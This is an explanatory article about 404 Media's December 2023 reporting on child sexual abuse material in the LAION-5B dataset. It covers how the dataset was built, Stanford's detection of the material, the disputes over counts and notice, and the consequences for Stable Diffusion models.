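# 404 Media's reporting on child abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset

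## How LAION-5B was built, and the warnings before December 2023

LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022 for training AI models. On 20 December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) that LAION had taken the list offline because it included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had found the material and published his findings in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Outside experts had confirmed that just over a thousand of the images were CSAM. 404 Media added its own reporting, including on what the people who made and hosted the list had known beforehand.

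Samantha Cole, Joseph Cox, Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg had launched 404 Media four months earlier, in August 2023. All four had worked at Motherboard, VICE's technology site. They own the company and write and edit the site themselves, covering hacking, cybercrime, sex and artificial intelligence, among other subjects.

### From web pages to a list of links

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, 2026). Early that year, OpenAI had presented two models trained on large numbers of captioned images but had not released the images. The largest open collections of the time held around 10 million image-text pairs, Schuhmann wrote in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (2021), the announcement of LAION's first big release. LAION-5B followed in March 2022 and was fourteen times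 larger than that release. Its sponsors were Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models and datasets.

LAION-5B was built from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has saved public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team searched the code of these pages for images with "alt text", the short description that a screen reader reads aloud to a blind visitor. The team used this text as the caption. About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images, because the next step needed the images as well as their addresses. The team removed captions of fewer than five characters, files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and duplicates.

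What remained went through CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP turns the image into a list of 512 numbers, a vector, and does the same with the caption. A picture and a text that belong together should give vectors that point in similar directions, and the measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the image's vector and v is the caption's. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. LAION dropped English image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion.

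Most of the selection depended on the exact cut-off. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down* that raising it by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs. They also calculated that looking at each image for one second would take 781 years of full-time work, so people checked only small samples by eye. CLIP tests only whether the caption and picture agree, so an illegal image with an accurate caption passes as easily as a legal one.

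LAION dealt with unwanted content mostly by labeling it. A second model, built on CLIP's vectors, gave each image an "unsafe score" between 0 and 1, which estimated how likely the image was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. It marked about 3% of the images as unsafe. In a hand-checked test, an earlier version of this classifier had caught 96% of explicit images and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones. Schuhmann and colleagues chose to tag offensive images and leave them in, partly so that other researchers could study them, and let each user decide what to filter out. They warned that the tags were imperfect and that nobody should put a model trained on the unfiltered data into a product. Because the score estimated explicitness, lawful pornography and an image of abuse could both score close to 1.

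Each entry in LAION-5B holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions, CLIP similarity and the scores, but not the image itself. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images from their original sites. LAION supplied a tool that could fetch the whole set in a week using ten machines. Schuhmann and colleagues considered this arrangement a safeguard, because an image that its host deletes automatically drops out of LAION-5B. However, the deletion only affects later downloads, and anyone who downloaded the image earlier still has it.

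### What the filters caught

The 2021 announcement describes how LAION tried to keep illegal images out. CLIP compared each picture with a list of ordinary and sexual categories. If the two closest categories were both sexual, LAION tagged the picture "NSFW" (not safe for work); if only one was, "UNSURE"; and if neither was, "UNLIKELY". Among the pictures tagged NSFW or UNSURE, LAION deleted those whose captions contained words related to children or teenagers. It then compared the pictures themselves with categories and deleted any whose two closest matches included a category describing minors. Schuhmann said LAION did this because it "cannot guarantee that the contents of Common Crawl are free" of illegal material, and that the procedure erred on the side of deleting too much.

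The filter's weak point was its first step, because a picture that CLIP wrongly tagged UNLIKELY never reached the checks for children. According to the announcement, LAION's team looked through 3,456 pairs from the finished dataset and found twelve explicit images, eight of which the automatic tag had missed. The numbers are tiny, the twelve images were not necessarily illegal, and the sample could not include pairs that the filter had already deleted. Still, the same rate across all 413 million pairs would mean nearly a million explicit images without a tag. Schuhmann considered the overall share of explicit images, under 1%, low enough not to matter.

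The team improved the tagging for LAION-5B but wrote only one sentence about illegal content in the main paper, stating that they had used CLIP's vectors "to filter out such samples". When the Stanford study appeared, LAION (2023) cited its "rigorous filters" and referred readers back to the 2021 list. In 2024, LAION acknowledged that its filters had missed some links to illegal content.

Thiel gave LAION some credit for trying. "But the mechanisms they used were just not super impressive," he told 404 Media, adding that LAION did not appear to have consulted any child-safety experts at the start. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), he said that some of the filter's terms stood for legal concepts, which an image model has not been trained to recognise and which people who post such images do not put in their captions. Thiel had not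 contacted LAION before publishing, so his remark about experts was a judgement based on what LAION had made public. LAION's reply does not contradict it. The only child-protection body named in the reply is Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), with which LAION said it was "currently" working in December 2023.

### Fingerprints, and who may look

Such a body could have offered a way to recognise images that investigators had already identified. The IWF, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) keep lists of "hashes", short fingerprints computed from image files. A hash lets a computer recognise a listed picture without anyone looking at it.

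An exact hash, commonly MD5 or SHA, is a string of characters computed from the bytes of a file. An identical copy of a photo has the same hash, but shrinking the photo changes its bytes and produces an entirely different hash, even though anyone would recognise the same picture. A perceptual hash is computed from how the picture looks, so the original and the smaller version get identical or nearly identical hashes, and software counts them as a match if the difference is small enough. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known system of this type. Accepting near matches occasionally produces a false one, which is one reason Thiel had C3P check his results. Neither kind of hash can identify a picture that is not already on a list.

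Thiel told Hendrix that, with help from a child-safety organisation, LAION could have removed all known CSAM while it was assembling the dataset. That seems right in principle, because LAION's machines had downloaded every picture to run CLIP on it. But the PhotoDNA service that Stanford used accepted five queries a second by default, as Thiel remembered it. At that speed, checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years, and checking the 3% of images that LAION had marked as unsafe would take about thirteen months. LAION would have had to ask Microsoft or one of the child-protection bodies for a faster arrangement.

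US federal law makes it a crime to possess CSAM, and most American institutions, including Stanford, have no legal permission to view suspected images to verify them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that its researchers viewed no abuse content. Few organisations are allowed to examine such images. C3P may do so under Canadian law, and the IWF works under a memorandum with British prosecutors. Two researchers at Purdue University told 404 Media that local police had deputised them, and that they could do this kind of work only in a secure room on law-enforcement premises.

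People said they had seen something suspicious in LAION-5B, or that a caption sounded wrong, Thiel recalled, but nobody had measured anything, and anyone who went looking risked breaking the law.

### The warnings, 2021 to 2023

In the earliest exchange that 404 Media found, from 2021, a researcher asked on LAION's public Discord server how LAION dealt with illegal material that might be in its data. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer and later a co-author of the LAION-5B paper, replied that he guessed distributing a link to such an image could count as illegal. He wrote that LAION had tried to remove such things, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". The messages support 404 Media's conclusion that LAION's leadership had been aware since 2021 that its data might contain illegal material, but they do not show that anyone at LAION knew of a particular image. Schuhmann's announcement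 that August had also told the public something similar. The date of the exchange counts against LAION because it later released a far larger dataset, built in the same way, after Vencu had put his doubt in writing.

Outsiders had raised broader concerns by then. In October 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe published an audit of multimodal datasets, with misogyny and pornography in its title. Schuhmann and colleagues name it among the investigations of LAION-400M that led them to improve the tags for LAION-5B. Better tags can alert careful users, but they don't remove illegal links.

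The first warning on record about a specific entry in LAION-5B came in August 2022, when someone reported one to Hugging Face, where the dataset was available for download. The report, as 404 Media quotes it, flagged "an example that describes something related to pedophilia". An engineer who had worked on the dataset replied seven months later, in March 2023, that the link was dead but LAION's side had removed the entry anyway because the caption was inappropriate. The report concerned the caption, and with the link dead, the engineer could no longer establish what the picture had shown. It is unclear from the exchange who at Hugging Face or LAION had read the report before March.

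Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, came across that old report and thought the delay "highly questionable". He had himself found an entry in the copy on Hugging Face whose caption appeared to describe the exploitation of a child, and he complained on Twitter. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), developers had been flagging at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023. After these complaints, neither LAION nor Hugging Face could treat the problem as purely hypothetical, but they still had only suspicious text attached to a link, which nobody entitled to look had confirmed.

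Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, answered on the social network Mastodon. She wrote that people had put a lot of time and energy into searching for CSAM, "and none has been found", and that some of her colleagues were facing attacks as if they were paedophiles. There is no reason to doubt that she reported the searches accurately, but her post did not explain how anyone had searched. Finding nothing in a list of 5.85 billion links means little unless the search uses the right tools. Hugging Face's own content scanning was poorly suited to the task. The company later told 404 Media that a dataset made of links to outside content "poses additional challenges". If the scanned files held web addresses and captions but no pictures, the scans could not check the pictures themselves.

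Champandard took his suspicion to Thiel, who had access to PhotoDNA and had just spent months studying how image generators produce abuse imagery. In his interview with Hendrix, Thiel said an outside party had reported problematic content and failed to get any action. Thiel's group ran that first sample of links through PhotoDNA, which found no matches either. In about September 2023, the group began working out a better way to search.

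## What Stanford found and what 404 Media reported in December 2023

Thiel needed to search LAION-5B without putting illegal images on Stanford's computers or exposing anyone there to them. His group already had part of a solution in PhotoDNA, which it routinely used to check social media posts collected for other research so that it wouldn't store abuse images by accident. In Stanford's setup, a researcher submitted only a link, and Microsoft's computers fetched and checked the image.

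### The search, step by step

At five queries a second the group could not check everything, so it began with samples whose captions and LAION unsafe scores suggested CSAM. When some of these matched, it refined the selection and sent PhotoDNA the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most explicit. This made the search feasible but carried over the classifier's mistakes, because abuse images with low unsafe scores never reached PhotoDNA. The service also could not check pictures that had gone offline or recognise those missing from its list.

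Analysts at C3P then sorted the matches by type of abuse and set aside false alarms and pictures in which they could not judge the person's age. The next step used the confirmed images as starting points, and Thiel told Hendrix that a stray photo of a toaster among them would have spoiled it. False matches do happen. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which describes another large set of captioned images, reports 92 PhotoDNA matches in a sample from a scraped collection. All 92 were deleted, but the paper describes them as probably false because a Google model had not flagged them. That judgment relied on a second program rather than on human reviewers like those who checked Stanford's matches.

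The group next used the CLIP vectors that LAION had computed to compare pictures with captions. Pictures of similar things have vectors that lie close together, so the group could find the entries nearest to a confirmed image. Thiel compared this to a reverse image search that matches pictures more by theme than by appearance. The group then submitted the nearest entries, hundreds of thousands in all, to PhotoDNA as new candidates.

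MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the study's figures for one segment of the dataset, where PhotoDNA had found 27 matches. A search for neighbours of those matches produced 2,773 more candidates. Of the 1,954 still online, 88 matched, or about one in 22, a far higher rate than in the dataset as a whole. The 88 matches came from only 43 different pictures, some appearing up to eight times. The neighbour search could find images that LAION's classifier had scored too low, but PhotoDNA still had to recognise them.

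To find images that no child-protection body had yet listed, Stanford used a classifier from Thorn, an American non-profit that develops child-safety technology. The classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM. Stanford set up a temporary cloud system to run it on pictures that PhotoDNA had not flagged, and sent the links with the highest scores to C3P. C3P's analysts could weed out false positives but could not find CSAM that the classifier had missed, and outsiders had little basis for estimating how much that was. In November 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) still described the few classifiers that platforms used for unknown material as opaque, and welcomed OpenAI's publication of test results for its own classifier as a rare exception.

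Finally, NCMEC gave the group access to its exact hashes of known CSAM. LAION's metadata also contained exact hashes of the pictures, which LAION had computed in early 2023 so that nobody could replace the image behind a link unnoticed. Comparing two lists of hashes requires no download, so this step could find a known picture even after its link had stopped working. It missed every copy that someone had resized or re-saved. Thiel called it "not the most desirable way to do it", but in a dataset of this size, it still found a number of known images.

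### Which number is which

Thiel counted 3,226 entries in LAION-5B as suspected CSAM, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) did not clear the other 2,218. The Stanford Internet Observatory said C3P confirmed matches "where possible", and analysts cannot check an image if its link is dead. LAION later described the 1,008 as links that still worked in December 2023, which suggests that dead links explain at least part of the gap. LAION also noted that the 1,008 included images rated "likely CSAM", so the analysts were not equally sure of all of them. C3P itself has since confirmed that it helped validate the findings.

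News reports did not always distinguish between the two numbers. The Associated Press's *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) mentioned "more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse", but its headline and opening sentence omitted the word "suspected". Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) used the validated number in its headline. 404 Media gave both numbers in its first sentence, but later wrote that the researchers had identified "at least 2,000" suspected entries and confirmed them with third parties. That figure matches neither total and may be left over from an earlier draft.

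In The Verge, David (2023) reported a fourth number, "at least 1,679 illegal images", in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*. Its origin is unclear. The study's abstract gives no total, only "many hundreds of instances" of known CSAM and "many new candidates" that others verified. Stanford's repository lists seven revisions of Thiel's study, dated from 21 December 2023 to 23 April 2024. David's article appeared on 20 December, so the number is unlikely to come from a later correction. It could be a subtotal for one of the search methods, or come from a version that Stanford gave to journalists in advance. Unless the number can be traced to the study, 1,008 is the safer figure for confirmed material.

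As a share of the dataset, the confirmed images are almost nothing:

1,008 / 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.00000017, or 0.000017%

That is one entry in about 5.8 million, or one in 1.8 million if all 3,226 suspected entries are counted. In *Suffice it to say that everyone in possession of a copy of …*, the security blogger Alec Muffett based an objection on such numbers. He assumed a generous 5,000 images, calculated a share of one in a million, and pointed out that American food regulators tolerate a higher share of rodent droppings in flour. He asked how much filtering Thiel would consider enough if some contamination is unavoidable.

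Thiel had conceded that any crawl of the public internet will pick up some CSAM, but he objected that LAION had collected data on that scale without adequate safeguards. Muffett's question has a fairly clear answer for known images, which is to check them against the existing lists. The comparison with flour is also flawed, because dilution makes a trace of dirt harmless but does not make a picture of a child's abuse less illegal or less harmful to that child. The images' tiny share of the dataset matters more to the separate question of how much they affected the models trained on it.

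### Why the count is too low

Thiel called his result "a significant undercount" because the industry's hash lists are incomplete, many pictures had disappeared from the web, Stanford had no access to the images LAION had originally downloaded, and the unsafe scores were not very accurate. Stanford also searched only about half a percent of the dataset, or more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Because Stanford had picked out the entries most likely to be illegal, multiplying its count by 180 would not give a valid figure for the whole dataset.

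About 30% of the links that Stanford checked were dead. If dead links had led to CSAM as often as live ones, the true number would be roughly 1.4 times the number found (1/0.7). Thiel estimated that it was 30 to 50% higher than the number found. Even that may be low, because hosts probably take down illegal pictures faster than ordinary ones.

Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the overall problem might be two to five times as large as what the group had found. He did not specify which count he meant, so the range could be roughly 2,000 to 5,000 images, based on the count of 1,008, or 6,500 to 16,000, based on the count of 3,226. The estimate was an informed guess rather than a calculation. In 2024, LAION checked the dataset against much larger hash lists and found 2,236 matching links.

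The guess matters because the study's most quoted sentence depends on more than the confirmed images. Thiel wrote that anyone who had a copy of LAION-5B with the images downloaded, even as late as 2023, possessed "thousands of illegal images". C3P had confirmed about one thousand, so the larger number is an inference, though a plausible one given the suspected entries and the undercount. Thiel was more cautious when he told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set had CSAM unless they "took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

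### The article in 404 Media

Stanford gave 404 Media the study before publication. 404 Media took the counts, the description of the search and the longer quotations about its results from that copy. It also interviewed Thiel about the study and added material from outside it, including LAION's Discord messages from 2021 and Champandard's account of the slow response to the Hugging Face report.

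Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the IWF, spoke to 404 Media months before the finding, when nobody had yet established that large datasets contained abuse images. He said victims would not have expected a machine to learn from pictures of their abuse, and that removing those pictures from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, mattered enormously to them. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology, thought victims would be "absolutely disgusted" but perhaps not surprised, since they had watched their images circulate for years.

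404 Media also asked forensic researchers why dataset builders had not dealt with the problem. "Companies just don't want to know," said Marcus Rogers of Purdue University. Bryce Westlake, who teaches forensic science, thought builders kept quiet because the public would accept only a dataset with no CSAM, which he considered impossible. Both men were giving opinions about the industry, and neither offered evidence of what anyone at LAION had been thinking. LAION had publicly described its filters and their limits in 2021. Rogers' colleague Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar offered a better comparison. She studies hands and knuckles because they can identify people in abuse images, but she refused to collect suitable pictures from adult forums because she could not verify the age of the people in them.

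404 Media found no precedent on liability for a scraper that picks up illegal images. American law covers image files and stored data that can be converted into an image, but it was unclear whether it covers a list of links. Someone who has downloaded the images to train a model is in a different legal position from someone who holds only the list. Even for downloaded images, Thiel told Hendrix, the law was meant for more deliberate collecting than picking up a thousand illegal files among nearly six billion. American online services must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but they have no general duty to look for it. 404 Media also noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had in five cases made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data.

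Hugging Face answered "Yes" when 404 Media asked whether it would act against datasets found to link to CSAM. It added that its staff cannot see a dataset before someone uploads it, and that it relies on automated scans, community moderation and user reports. Stability AI stressed to 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the data.

404 Media changed the article three times on 20 December. At 8:19 a.m. New York time, it removed the word "suspected" from the headline because outside experts had validated 1,008 entries. The change was fair because the headline said only that LAION-5B contained child abuse material, although most of the 3,226 entries remained suspected.

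The second change, at 11:20, corrected what 404 Media had written about the origin of the images. Common Crawl cannot crawl Twitter, Instagram or Facebook. The article still cites the millions of reports that Facebook and Instagram make to NCMEC each year, which show how common CSAM is on mainstream platforms but not how it got into LAION-5B. The correction seems to conflict with the Stanford Internet Observatory's statement, which lists mainstream social media among the sources. One possible explanation is that other websites embed pictures stored on a social network's servers. Common Crawl can save such a page, and LAION would then have taken the picture's address from it.

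Thiel said known images were still on large platforms because platforms usually check a picture only when a user uploads it. Pictures uploaded before a platform introduced the check, or added to the hash lists only after they were uploaded, stay up unless the platform scans its old files.

At 1:32 p.m., 404 Media corrected a statement about Google, which had trained its image generator Imagen on LAION-400M, the earlier and smaller dataset, not on LAION-5B. Google said it had used LAION-400M only for the first research version of Imagen, which it never released, and that no later version used any LAION data. The correction did not establish that LAION-400M was free of child abuse material. Jones (2023), in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*, reported in Fortune that Stanford had scanned only LAION-5B for the study.

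404 Media was one of several outlets that published the story that morning. Bloomberg published at 7:00 New York time, and AP, Forbes, Axios, The Verge and The Register also ran it that day. Common Crawl's head, Rich Skrenta, told AP that LAION was responsible for checking the material before using it. Thiel told AP that a scrape of the whole internet, if anyone made one at all, should have stayed within a research operation, and that LAION should not have released it openly without far more scrutiny.

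### The takedown and the dispute over notice

By then LAION-5B was offline. On Tuesday, 19 December, LAION told AP and 404 Media that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets, including LAION-400M, "in an abundance of caution". In a notice that The Register saw that day, LAION announced "regular maintenance procedures" to remove links to suspicious content and said the datasets would return in the second half of January. The notice did not mention Stanford.

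A second statement by LAION, also dated 19 December, did refer to press reports about the study. Those reports appeared the next morning, so LAION may have written or revised the text after that date. LAION added that, following a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it wanted to point out that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data. LAION could withdraw its own copies but could not recall those that others had downloaded.

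In August 2024, LAION complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg, one day before publication, and not from Stanford, which it said had known of the problem for weeks or even months. LAION argued that this broke with normal practice in computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw first tells the people responsible and gives them reasonable time to fix it before the public, including anyone who might exploit it, finds out. It said Stanford's silence had left the links available for longer than necessary.

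Thiel confirmed to 404 Media in December that he had not communicated with LAION before the release, and said he did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". His group had instead reported the links to the child-protection bodies NCMEC and C3P, and by publication the pictures were being removed from the websites that hosted them. LAION could only delete the links, whereas removal at the source protects victims from everyone who might come across the pictures. There was also little reason to expect a quick response to a private warning, given how long the report to Hugging Face had gone unanswered.

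Still, LAION has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether Stanford should have warned it earlier. Stanford could have warned LAION as well as reporting the pictures to NCMEC and C3P. Thiel was unsure whether publishing a list of links to CSAM would be legal, but a warning did not need to contain any links. In 2024 he gave LAION hashes, which do not reveal where a picture is. LAION withdrew the dataset within a day of hearing from Bloomberg. It might have reacted more slowly without reporters calling, but an earlier warning would have given it the chance to stop new downloads while Stanford finished its work.

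## What the finding meant for Stable Diffusion

Withdrawing LAION-5B did not change the image generators that companies had already trained with it. The most widely used was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the New York company Runway released in 2022. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Reports on the Stanford study tended to treat three separate claims as one: that LAION-5B linked to CSAM, that Stable Diffusion had learned from CSAM, and that this was why people could make new CSAM with it.

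The claim that LAION-5B contained CSAM is well supported, since C3P validated 1,008 of the images. The claim that Stable Diffusion was trained on CSAM needs more evidence, because Stanford searched the whole dataset and no company had trained Stable Diffusion on all of it. Thiel was careful in the study's abstract, writing that "parts of" the dataset had gone into the models and that he wanted to measure how far CSAM "may have played a role". The Stanford Internet Observatory was less careful in its announcement, writing that the models "are trained directly on CSAM". Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) made the same claim in its headline and attributed it to Stanford.

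### Which pictures went into the models

Developers usually publish a model card, a short document on how they built a model and what it is for. *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the research group behind the early versions, covers versions 1.1 to 1.4. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* adds version 1.5, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the successor. Version 1.5's training had four stages. It continued from the weights of version 1.2, which had continued from those of 1.1.

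| Stage | Pictures used | Training steps | Unsafe-score cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, first part | The English-caption part of LAION-5B, 2.32 billion pairs | 237,000 | None listed |
| 1.1, second part | 170 million high-resolution pictures from LAION-5B | 194,000 | None listed |
| 1.2 | English-caption pictures with a high "aesthetic" score, a minimum size and probably no watermark | 515,000 | None listed |
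| 1.5 | About 600 million pictures with an aesthetic score of at least 5 | 595,000 | None listed |
| Version 2, trained from scratch | Part of LAION-5B with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5 | 550,000, then 850,000 at higher resolution | 0.1 |

In each step, the software adds noise to a batch of pictures, the model estimates that noise with the help of the captions, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The cards give a batch size of 2,048, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the English part the first stage covered:

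237,000 × 2,048 ≈ 485 million pictures

485 million / 2.32 billion ≈ 21%

When LAION broke down its matches by section of the dataset in 2024, Thiel's hashes alone accounted for 788 in the English part. If the developers drew pictures at random and used no filter beyond those on the card, about 165 of these would have been in the first stage of training (0.21 × 788). Some links may have been dead by the time of training, and LAION could not tell how many of its matches were really CSAM. But even if only half were, the first stage would be expected to include about 80, and the chance that it included none is practically zero. Stable Diffusion 1.1, from which 1.5 was developed, was therefore very likely trained on CSAM.

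Less is known about the later stages. LAION had built its earliest aesthetic subsets only from pictures with an unsafe score below 0.5, which would have removed nearly all the known CSAM. The cards for the 1.x models list no such limit. LAION supplied the 600 million pictures to CompVis and describes that set only by its aesthetic score. Thiel told Hendrix that the first models had used a broad cross-section of the dataset, and that the highly explicit material, where most of the CSAM was, "was all included". The lack of a listed limit supports his account, but the first stage used only about a fifth of the available pictures, so "all" is too strong.

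For version 2, the developers removed pictures with an unsafe score above 0.1, a strict limit that also removed many harmless pictures. LAION reported that the overwhelming majority of its matches scored above 0.99 and that the lowest scored 0.95. The same document mentions 92 samples from Thiel with scores below 0.95, which is hard to reconcile with that minimum. At most 92 of the entries Thiel had identified could have got past the filter, and possibly none did. CSAM that Thiel had not identified could still have got through if it had a low unsafe score.

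404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) said the finding meant that any model trained on the dataset "was trained on abusive material". That is true of a model trained on every picture in LAION-5B, and very probably of the Stable Diffusion 1.x models. It is not necessarily true of version 2, whose developers used LAION-5B but filtered out almost everything that Stanford later found. Outsiders cannot check the claim for some other companies' models. Forbes reported that Midjourney, another image generator, also used LAION-5B, but Midjourney did not answer Forbes's questions and had not published which pictures it used. Stanford had concentrated on Stable Diffusion partly because its makers disclosed their training data. OpenAI said it used no LAION data, and Google's Imagen had used only the older LAION-400M.

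### Stability AI's answer

Stability AI told 404 Media that Runway, not Stability AI, had released version 1.5, that the study concerned LAION-5B as a whole, and that "Stability AI models were trained on a filtered subset". It said it had then trained its models further to reduce remaining problems, and that it blocked unsafe requests and outputs on its own platform.

The model card for version 2 supports Stability AI's point about filtering. The cards for the 1.x models list only filters for image size, watermarks and aesthetic quality, and the first stage of training used none of these. In its answer, Stability AI did not say which versions it meant, or whether anyone had compared the training images with a list of known CSAM. Its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, told Forbes that the company was "not aware of any confirmed cases of CSAM on our platform", but this statement was about the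 platform where customers make images and did not address the training data.

Who released Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't affect the question of what it was trained on. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), a commentary by AI safety specialists, Stability AI had paid for the computing power used to produce the dataset and train the model. The model cards for versions 1.1, 1.5 and 2 all list the same two developers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser. Stability AI can fairly say that it did not publish 1.5 and that it filtered later models much more strictly, but it has less reason to treat the origins of 1.5 as another company's concern.

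### What the training may have changed

An image generator can draw things that were not in its training data. For example, according to the Stable Diffusion cards, the model can draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, which it can put together from pictures of astronauts, horses and Mars. In the same way, a model trained on pornography and ordinary photos of children may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no CSAM. This ability has limits, and the cards also list a red cube on top of a blue sphere as something the model struggles to draw.

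Six months before the LAION study, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by Stanford and Thorn, had linked the growing realism of AI-generated adult images to CSAM, because people were using the same models and techniques to make both. *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported that anti-abuse researchers believed at the time that the models were combining what they had learned from "two separate buckets" of pictures. Stability AI also knew of the risk. When users complained that version 2 could no longer produce nudes, its then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model containing both explicit content and images of children, The Decoder reported.

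The LAION study left this explanation in place. 404 Media quoted Thiel as writing that the presence of CSAM did not necessarily have a drastic influence on a model's output beyond its ability to combine concepts, but that "it likely does still exert influence". Other coverage was less cautious. O'Brien and Hadero wrote that the images "have made it easier" for AI systems to produce explicit pictures of children, and IEEE Spectrum attributed the models' ability to having "seen examples before".

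Testing the effect of CSAM directly would mean training two models that differ only in whether their data contained it, and comparing their output. Nobody can lawfully do this in the United States, where possessing the pictures and trying to generate new ones are both crimes. The available evidence is indirect, and it does not suggest a large general effect. On the estimate above, about one picture in three million in the first training stage was suspected CSAM, while explicit adult pictures and ordinary photos of children would have numbered in the millions.

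Repetition is a better reason to think a few pictures could affect the model. The developers of the 1.x models wrote on the model card that they had not removed duplicates and had seen "some degree of memorization" of repeated pictures. The Stanford study also found identical copies of abuse images among the entries in LAION-5B. Thiel was concerned that this reinforced images of particular victims, and he told 404 Media that the model's output might resemble real people in the data. This concern is narrower than the claim that CSAM gave the model its ability, and it fits what the developers saw with other pictures. No published test has shown that Stable Diffusion memorized a picture of abuse.

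A Thorn case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" because its training data contained CSAM and because it had learned from both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. The case study does not estimate how much each factor contributed. If adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children alone are enough for a model to generate CSAM, deleting every known abuse image from LAION-5B before training might have left the model nearly as easy to misuse, though it would have spared the victims a further use of their pictures.

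### The call to withdraw version 1.5

Removing pictures from a list is fairly simple, but a finished model has no entry for each picture to delete. Thiel wrote in the study that removing material from the models was "the most difficult task". He recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. He told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of such models, and that most of the harm came from them rather than the dataset.

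Thiel's case against Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not depend on how much the CSAM had changed the model. He called it "a pretty clear net negative" because it tended to sexualise women, sometimes even when a user asked for clothed figures, and because people were using models that appeared to derive from Stable Diffusion to make explicit pictures of schoolchildren. He knew of at least five such cases at schools within a couple of months. IEEE Spectrum also made the moral argument that even harmless use of the model revictimises the children whose abuse went into its training. That argument depends only on the pictures having been in the training data, so it is strong for 1.5 but would not necessarily apply to every model trained on part of LAION-5B.

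Lloyd Richardson of C3P doubted that withdrawing the model would undo much, because many people already had it on their own computers. "We can't take that back," he told O'Brien and Hadero. Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the model, which would at least make it harder for new users to get.

Runway left Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face for eight months after the finding. It was the most popular image generator there, and Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, counted more than 6 million downloads in a single month of 2024. Runway removed it on Thursday, 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source,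 researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, and did not mention child abuse. IEEE Spectrum thought its contributors' questions had prompted the decision. The timing makes that plausible, but Runway never confirmed it. Hugging Face said only that it had not taken the model down itself.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after the removal. Another large platform still offered it that week, along with hundreds of models derived from it, and said it would act only on evidence of misuse. Users also uploaded copies to Hugging Face, and at least one was still there in August 2026. Thiel, who praised LAION's work on the dataset, told reporters that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

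### Removing children from the training data

If models can combine concepts, developers who want to prevent them from generating CSAM have to keep sexual content or pictures of children out of the training data. The training data for Stable Diffusion 2 excluded most explicit pictures, but researchers later showed that the model could still produce some sexual content. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended removing pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the companies that pledged to follow their recommendations, although nobody had tested whether such filtering worked.

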